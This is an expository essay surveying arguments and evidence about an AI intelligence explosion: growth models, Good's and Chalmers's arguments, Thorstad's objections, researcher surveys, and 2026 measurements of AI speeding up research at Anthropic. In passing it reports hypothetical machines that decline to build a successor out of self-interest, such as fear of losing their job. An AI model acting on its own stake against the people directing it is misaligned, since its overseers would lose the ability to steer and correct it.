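Ord gives two examples that show how sharp the border is between singular and non-singular growth. In the first, the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, and each multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of present ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. But there is no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. In the second, the rounds shrink slightly faster (round n takes 1/n^1.01 years), and they add only 1 point, then ½, then ⅓. This growth is singular, with the singularity about a hundred years away, but after 25 months ability has risen by only about 2 points.

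Most people would be far more alarmed by the first machine, which never reaches a singularity. The classification depends on what happens at infinity, so it may be of little use for predicting the next ten years. Ord recognises this limitation and warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without singular growth.

Generation time also differs from doubling time, which is easier to measure and appears more often in forecasts. A loop that doubles ability with each one-second round has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it with each two-second round. If the gains grow quickly enough, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even if every round takes a year, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42. Kurzweil's shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of super-exponential growth but not of singular growth. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report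 their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### Solomonoff's model with a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades, and improving a base model's main training run takes months. Changing the program around a model may take only seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. AI could shorten many of these loops, but each probably has a minimum length.

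Ord's version of Solomonoff's model can easily include such a minimum. The doublings still take two years, one year, half a year and so on until they reach the minimum, after which every doubling takes the same time. The table gives computing speed as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years elapsed | No floor | Three-month floor | Six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
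| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | no value | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 64 |
| 10 | no value | 537 million | 65,536 |

If the doubling time cannot fall below three months, there is no singularity, and growth eventually becomes exponential at 16-fold a year. For the first three years and nine months, growth is the same as it would be with no floor, so the early acceleration cannot be used to tell whether a floor exists. Lowering the floor from six months to three makes computing speed about 8,000 times as high by the tenth year.

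Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth in AI ability. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time to develop and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much steeper, and it finally flattens as ability nears a ceiling. This assumes that each generation improves ability by a constant percentage. If each generation adds a constant amount instead, growth becomes linear once generation times reach their minimum.

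### What the curve measures

There is no agreed way to measure intelligence, and the shape of its growth curve depends on the measure used. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player will beat another. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady pace, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. It is unclear whether their progress should be described as linear or exponential.

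Switching between those two scales can't create or remove a singular date, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can. A program that gets 90% of its tasks right fails on average once in every 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If its accuracy reaches 100%, the number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, so a chart of that number would show a singularity on that date, while a chart of accuracy would only show a rise to 100%.

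Physicists faced this problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this singularity was an artefact of the coordinates. The singularity at the center remained whatever coordinates they used.

Ord has the same worry about a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, a group that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the computer tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at such tasks, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from a few examples. Skill repositories raise a similar difficulty because the number of entries can grow without limit, while the share of tasks that the agents complete cannot exceed 100%.

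### Exponentials and S-curves

A common objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that curves which look exponential eventually flatten. The standard model of this pattern is the logistic curve, or S-curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply exponentially while grass is plentiful, then more slowly, until their numbers level off. Modis argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of such curves for exponentials.

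Modis also estimates how much growth remains. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, which he considers a clear difference. The ceiling is then about seven times the present level. This estimate is sound if the trend has visibly begun to bend. Before then, the data don't limit how high the ceiling is, and it could be a million times higher. Modis assumes that nothing can seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a small seedling is vulnerable to rabbits. But this is only an analogy, and a technology's effect depends on what it can do now, not on how much better it will become.

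Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens. Computing had already gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. Modis answers that a series of S-curves can form one large S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find.

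Kurzweil and Modis have used much of the same historical data, but it hasn't settled their argument. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) fits both an exponential and an S-curve to a list of turning points in the history of the universe that Kurzweil also used. The S-curve was halfway to its ceiling in 1990. Modis writes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential predicted further turning points in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none came. The S-curve predicted the next one for about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a turning point, which is too late for the exponential and ten years too early for the S-curve. His new curve peaks at about the present and puts the next turning point around 2050 to 2052.

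That peak is weak evidence of a slowdown. Modis notes that everything before the Renaissance fits an exponential, so the downturn depends on a handful of recent events and on who chooses them. His list of 128 events includes 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he then checked and edited.

*Making AI Inevitable*, an outside assessment by Fisher and Severini (2025), criticizes both camps. In 2005 Modis expected internet use in the United States to level off at about 72% of the population, but it is now about 92% and still rising. Fisher and Severini think that an S-curve is reasonable for a percentage, which has a natural maximum, but that applying one to the whole of history assumes what it is supposed to explain. They also cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

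Ord and Kurzweil agree with Modis that growth must eventually meet a limit, so they disagree with him mainly about how high it is. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best achievable silicon chip, the best achievable neural network and a shortage of training data on subjects that people can't easily put into words. An intelligence explosion could also stall well below all of these because of flaws in the AI that started it.

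## The argument that machines will design ever better machines

All the growth equations take it for granted that better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. The classic reason for believing this is an argument that Good made in two sentences in 1965. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
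2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for that machine and for every machine after it, so there will be an intelligence explosion.

The second step is hard to deny, and the third follows from the definition of the machine. The fourth holds because the machine can improve on anything people could design, and people designed the machine. The argument depends most on the fifth step, but Good offered little support for it beyond the word "unquestionably". Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink until they hardly matter.

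A machine able to design a better one might not do so. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

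### A stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He defined three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gave three premises:

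1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is cautious. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a war or a ban intervenes.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as he admits, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether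 a machine is conscious or truly understands anything.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Parents already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar problem, since a more exact copy is only more like the original. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers can get a more capable system from the same method by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. The most advanced AI now comes from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

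For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, intelligence is more than a hundred times the human level. The argument only needs the thesis to hold for one kind of machine, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

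Now suppose that each gain is half the one before, so a 10% gain is followed by gains of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still improves on its designer, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. The argument therefore depends on how each gain compares with the previous one.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The premises treat intelligence as something a system can have 10% more of. Psychologists find that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and many attribute this to a single general ability. But an IQ score only places someone within a population, so a person who scores 110 isn't 10% more intelligent than a person who scores 100. The pattern found among people also may not hold among machines.

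According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected to the singularity partly on the grounds that if nobody knows how to measure intelligence, it is unclear what would be accelerating. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) took up the same problem and distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but no better. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Ord found the same difficulty in growth curves generally.

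However, Chalmers also gives a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on a general measure of intelligence. It uses two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to make systems that have G. H is an ability people care about, and a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. G might be programming, because a better programmer can write a better programming system, and H might be scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes and scientific reasoning rises with it, the conclusion still holds without anyone having to rank minds on a single scale.

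This is a good answer to the objection about measurement, but someone must now show that a particular ability amplifies itself, and then which other abilities rise with it. By this standard, a repository would need skills that help agents make better agents, and a collection of spreadsheet repairs would not be enough.

### From general ability to designing minds

A machine might surpass people at most tasks and still be mediocre at designing other machines. Good's definition excludes such a machine, which makes the first step of his argument harder to satisfy. AI that has surpassed the best humans in law, medicine and mathematics doesn't qualify if humans are still better at inventing new kinds of AI.

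Chalmers supports the link between ability and design with an example. He suggests that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but that it led to Turing designing a computer and the average person designing "nothing of importance".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticizes the example severely and mostly convincingly. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers. Nor is it obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that the systems he designed could design anything themselves. These objections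 remove the support for the proportionality thesis but do not show that it is false.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a more basic doubt because he thinks the ability to design such machines lies mostly in a civilisation and not in any single mind.

### Does each step make the next one possible?

Chalmers considers three ways the sequence might fail. People might already be near the top of what is possible, but it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just there. People might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Or each gain might be smaller than the last, which he considers the most serious. He replies that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, but the only support he gives is the Turing example.

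Designers might also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the machine worse. He thinks this unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways that some small change will usually improve it, and because designers can switch to a quite different design.

Walsh complained that believers in the singularity treat the human level as a critical threshold without good reason. Chalmers's argument doesn't need this threshold, because in principle a system well below human level could start the process if it could improve itself. But if the human level has no special status, surpassing it may not start the process either. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that Walsh accepted that AI could become superhuman and denied only that this would lead to runaway growth. Yampolskiy had considered similar obstacles and leaned towards expecting a singularity.

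### Machines that could but don't

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps people or machines from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that might prevent a singularity, his conclusion would be the trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. Governments might ban the research, or people might stop wanting to do it. An AI+ might decline to build a successor, either because people designed it that way or because it concluded, like the machine in the story, that a successor would be bad for it. Chalmers thinks motivation is most likely to prevent an explosion. But the cadets and staff he spoke with at the West Point military academy agreed that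 the United States would not try to stop such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Five objections to the growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months.

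**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** Thorstad argues that because growth of this kind is so unusual, people should think it improbable until they have many excellent reasons to expect it. His example is a 1960 model of world population that fitted the recent past but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. This is a sound starting rule, but the amount of evidence needed depends on how much growth is claimed. A tenfold rise in ability over ten years needs far less support than a thousandfold rise in two.

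**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. He says replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the remaining problems are hard no matter who works on them. But a growing research effort may still produce discoveries at a faster rate. Harder problems slow progress only if difficulty grows faster than research effort, and whether it does has to be measured.

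A single bottleneck can limit how much AI research speeds up. If a program spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on a step they can't, it will never run more than ten times as fast. AI research also depends on mining, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. Thorstad says in his discussion that bottlenecks will slow the process, but in his summary he says that a single one could "halt an intelligence explosion". The example supports only the first claim, since the program can still become almost ten times as fast.

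**Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Other routes to better AI will have their own limits. Chalmers had already accepted that such limits exist, but saw little reason to think human intelligence was anywhere near them. He also expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

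**More computing power doesn't bring proportionately more intelligence.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. So exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

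The strength of the last objection depends on its measures, and two of them, chess and Go ratings, are already logarithmic. It is still a fair challenge to anyone who predicts an explosion from faster chips. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a better measure that shows exponential growth, and says none of them has yet produced a plausible one.

Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for thinking that AI will be easy to improve. One is that an AI could quickly absorb a vast store of knowledge, such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that library, and it "has only taken us so far". This answer is a little too quick, because no person can read more than a small fraction of the library, and Thorstad himself says that AI is very good at handling large stocks of knowledge. But he is right that Bostrom gives no reason to expect a sudden leap from reading,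 and anyone who expects such a leap from a repository of skills needs to give one.

### The replies

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

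The model assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the computing power available to run AI researchers. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on an online forum, a commenter objected that two copies of an AI are not like two different people, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory. If the laboratory hires more engineers, it has to choose from those who are left, who will on average be worse than Ava. Copies of Ava would be as good as she is, and they could retrain and have new ideas of their own. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Neither had data on the question. The same worry applies to skill repositories, because agents that use the same procedures may come to make the same mistakes.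 Another reader found errors in some of the paper's figures, and Kirk-Giannini agreed to correct two.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI improving AI might still change models' capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite Thorstad in calling sustained growth towards infinity "a strong assumption", and expect friction to make growth level off long before then. But they add that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, so nobody knows when friction will start to limit growth. They estimate that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. They think this could produce anything from linear to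 exponential growth in ability, and that AI's own contribution to research could speed up growth further.

The objections rule out quite different things.

| Objection | Does it deny an explosion? | What else it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not one quantity | No, if some particular ability amplifies itself | How far a rise in one ability spreads to others |
| General ability doesn't bring design ability | Yes, for AI that is only good at other things | |
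| Each gain is a fixed fraction of the last | Yes | |
| Good ideas become harder to find | Only if difficulty outgrows research effort | Speed |
| Bottlenecks | Only if an essential step cannot improve at all | Speed |
| Physical limits | Only if the limits are close to present ability | Height |
| Computing power brings less than proportionate gains | No, if better designs make up the difference | Speed |
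| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | No | Confidence that it will happen |
| Defeaters | Yes, for as long as they last | |

Thorstad aims to put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, and doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible. He largely succeeds against the version he attacks, but that version is very demanding. Some of its supporters set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. A rise to only ten times human intelligence would fall well short of that, but it could still transform AI research.

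### Who accepts the argument

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a spring 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 answered. The questions concerned the period after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress worldwide. Answers to the second question varied widely, with the middle half running from 5% to 50%.

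In the same survey, half the respondents thought it unlikely or quite unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct", 29% thought it likely or quite likely, and the rest put the chances at about even. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer has been in the 41% to 60% range in all three rounds of the survey since 2016. However, the argument put to respondents was milder than Good's. It was only that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress will accelerate, including progress in AI. Someone can consistently give that even odds and still think a leap far beyond humans within two years is very unlikely.

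The 2016 answers are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job in roughly 80 to 120 years and a surgeon's in about 30 to 45. The estimate for AI researchers looks much too high, since AI already does part of AI research.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited for a smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes, so the researchers could explain their answers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts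 and recommendations. The interviewer asked whether they expected AI to automate AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and what risks they saw.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power.

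Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those in universities more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. One academic said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Either group's views might therefore reflect its surroundings as much as the evidence.

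The figures can't be generalized to the whole field. The sample was small and not random, most of those invited did not take part, and people who have published on self-improving AI are likely to take it seriously. One researcher developed the interview themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions into the categories used for some of the results.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce groundbreaking ideas, since even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell in advance which ideas will matter. Since then, AI systems have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as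 Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. They have also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only carry out other people's ideas. But a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas the only sure way to find out whether a new training method works at full scale is to pay for a full-scale training run.

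## Whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

Thorstad's comparison of research to a pond that nobody restocks leaves open whether the fish run out faster than the fishing fleet grows. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation, which Ord and other recent modellers have borrowed for AI (the sign ^ marks a power):

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each researcher is. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 62% if λ is 0.7, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate the same team can achieve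 by about 29%.

A team of fixed size therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 17 months, the third two years and the fifth four years. Jones argued that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the number of researchers had grown exponentially along with the population.

### When the researchers are software

AI researchers differ from human ones in that their own research can increase their numbers. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and suppose AI can already do research as well as people can. A laboratory's computers run 10,000 AI researchers. If a better algorithm halves the computing power each one needs, the same computers can run 20,000. The amount of AI labour is thus computing power (C) times efficiency, or L = C × A.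 Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power held constant, this is the growth equation from earlier with the returns parameter r equal to 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling harder by a factor of 2^β. If 2^λ is larger than 2^β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth keeps accelerating.

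The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |
| First ten together | 56 | 120 | 363 |
| All doublings | 64 | infinite | infinite |

In the first case, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in under five years and passes every finite level eight months later. In the last, the same thousandfold rise takes 30 years, even though AI does all the research and every improvement adds to the workforce. (As with all such equations, the singular date also assumes that the time needed to go around the loop can shrink to nothing.)

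Ord points out that this models a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its AI researchers to make more intelligent AI. In this model, a shared skill repository would mainly affect λ, because an agent that can look up what others have tried is less likely to repeat it.

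### How fast ideas have been getting harder to find

The best-known measurements of research productivity are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). They defined it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Moore's law is growth of about 35% a year, and keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They found that research productivity in the United States economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

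The equation suggests that the 18-fold rise, which people often cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion, is closer to evidence for one. When technology grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of research effort times λ must equal the growth rate of technology times β. Research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year and the chips improved by about 35% a year, so λ was about five times β, well above the threshold for runaway growth. Chip progress stayed steady because people designed the chips, and the number of people grew by only 7% a year. If each improvement in chips had enlarged the research workforce in proportion, as in the model of AI software, the same figures would imply a singularity.

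This calculation doesn't show that chip progress could really have exploded, because it leaves out the factories, which take years to build however many engineers there are. The ratio varies widely between fields, so AI research needs its own measurement. For the whole economy, the figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* put β at about three times λ, which is far too high for explosive growth.

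In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research would get much harder because of a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress slows. In Jones's terms, they were claiming that β is large. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it is fairly small.

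Allen and Greaves assumed that software as capable as a person would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Machine learning has since produced very capable systems without one. The brake on progress they described may well apply to neuroscience, but AI research avoided it.

### Estimates for AI software

The same steady-growth calculation gives a rough estimate for AI using only the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the last decade, and more recent work suggesting a fall of about sixfold a year. The growth rate of research effort is harder to establish, so the table shows the ratio of λ to β for several possible rates. Runaway growth requires a ratio above 1.

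| Yearly growth of research effort | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The ratio depends on what counts as research effort. Measured by the number of people, effort has grown fairly slowly, and the ratio is comfortably above 1. If the computing power spent on experiments also counts, effort has grown much faster, because the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The ratio could then fall below 1.

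Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more careful statistical methods to several kinds of software. They estimated about 0.8 for the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose developers record the changes they test, and about 1.4, with a wide margin of error, for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reviewed such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that a runaway was quite plausible, since most are near or above 1.

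These researchers also use the letter r, but for the ratio of λ to β rather than the power in the growth equation. The two numbers cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) considered any ratio from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible at the moment when AI takes over all the research, with 1.2 as the middle value. If no effort is duplicated, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before at a ratio of 1.2, 61% as long at 3.6, and almost three times as long at 0.4. In their model the ratio also falls as software approaches its limits, so growth eventually slows. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

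The range is a judgement based on computer-vision data, with adjustments in both directions, and its two ends imply very different futures. The measurements don't show whether AI speeds up AI software research faster than that research gets harder, though somewhat more of the evidence suggests that it does, which would lead to explosive progress.

### Experiments need computers

In the equations above, computing power matters only because it runs AI researchers. Real laboratories also need it for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it, and a million researchers who shared one computing centre would spend most of their time waiting to use it. This is the compute-bottleneck objection. Extra labour can't replace the missing experiments, at least not for long, and it can't make a training run finish sooner.

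How much this matters depends on how well labour and experiments substitute for each other. Suppose they matter equally, so that the speed of research is the square root of their product (what economists call a Cobb–Douglas formula). If the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by only 41%. A λ of 1 then shrinks to an effective 0.5, and growth runs away only if β is below 0.5.

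The effect is harsher if research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, since extra labour then achieves nothing once the computers are fully busy. Thorstad's point about a single slow step also applies to coding. Kwa, a researcher at METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, argues that if writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double the output. Anthropic has run into a small version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, AI now produces code there so quickly that human review has become the constraint.

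Davidson and others have answered the objection in two ways. Better researchers learn more from each experiment, because they choose more promising ideas, catch mistakes before a run begins and stop hopeless runs early. More importantly, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs to the square-root formula then double, so the speed of research doubles and the effective λ returns to 1.

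The second reply works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but not if they have to test ideas at the scale of the newest models, because that scale keeps rising and uses up the savings. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out which is true using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes. When they instead counted only how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the most advanced models, the two were complements, so a shortage of either would hold research back. Their answer therefore depended on which assumption they made, and they had data on only four companies.

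### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Until 2026, nearly all of this was theory. AI now does enough of the work for researchers to look for effects on the pace of progress.

Effective compute was already growing quickly before any such speed-up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year, the product of three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms (about 11, rounded down). They warn that each factor is uncertain, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. On a logarithmic scale, a little under half of this growth comes from better algorithms, the part that AI researchers could speed up without new chips.

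In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public its first regular figures on the share of a leading company's AI research that AI does. The company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI leads the work, doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic put about 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% at the level of collaboration or above. It found no kind of work that AI did fully autonomously.

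*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic got these figures by drawing about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records and sorting them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so Claude was grading its own contribution. The figures also measure AI's share of tasks rather than its share of progress. If the remaining three-quarters includes the decisions about which experiments to run, the AI-led quarter could grow considerably without speeding up progress much.

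Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before.

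An index that combines scores on many tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and Lorica notes that the ratio drops to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

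The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

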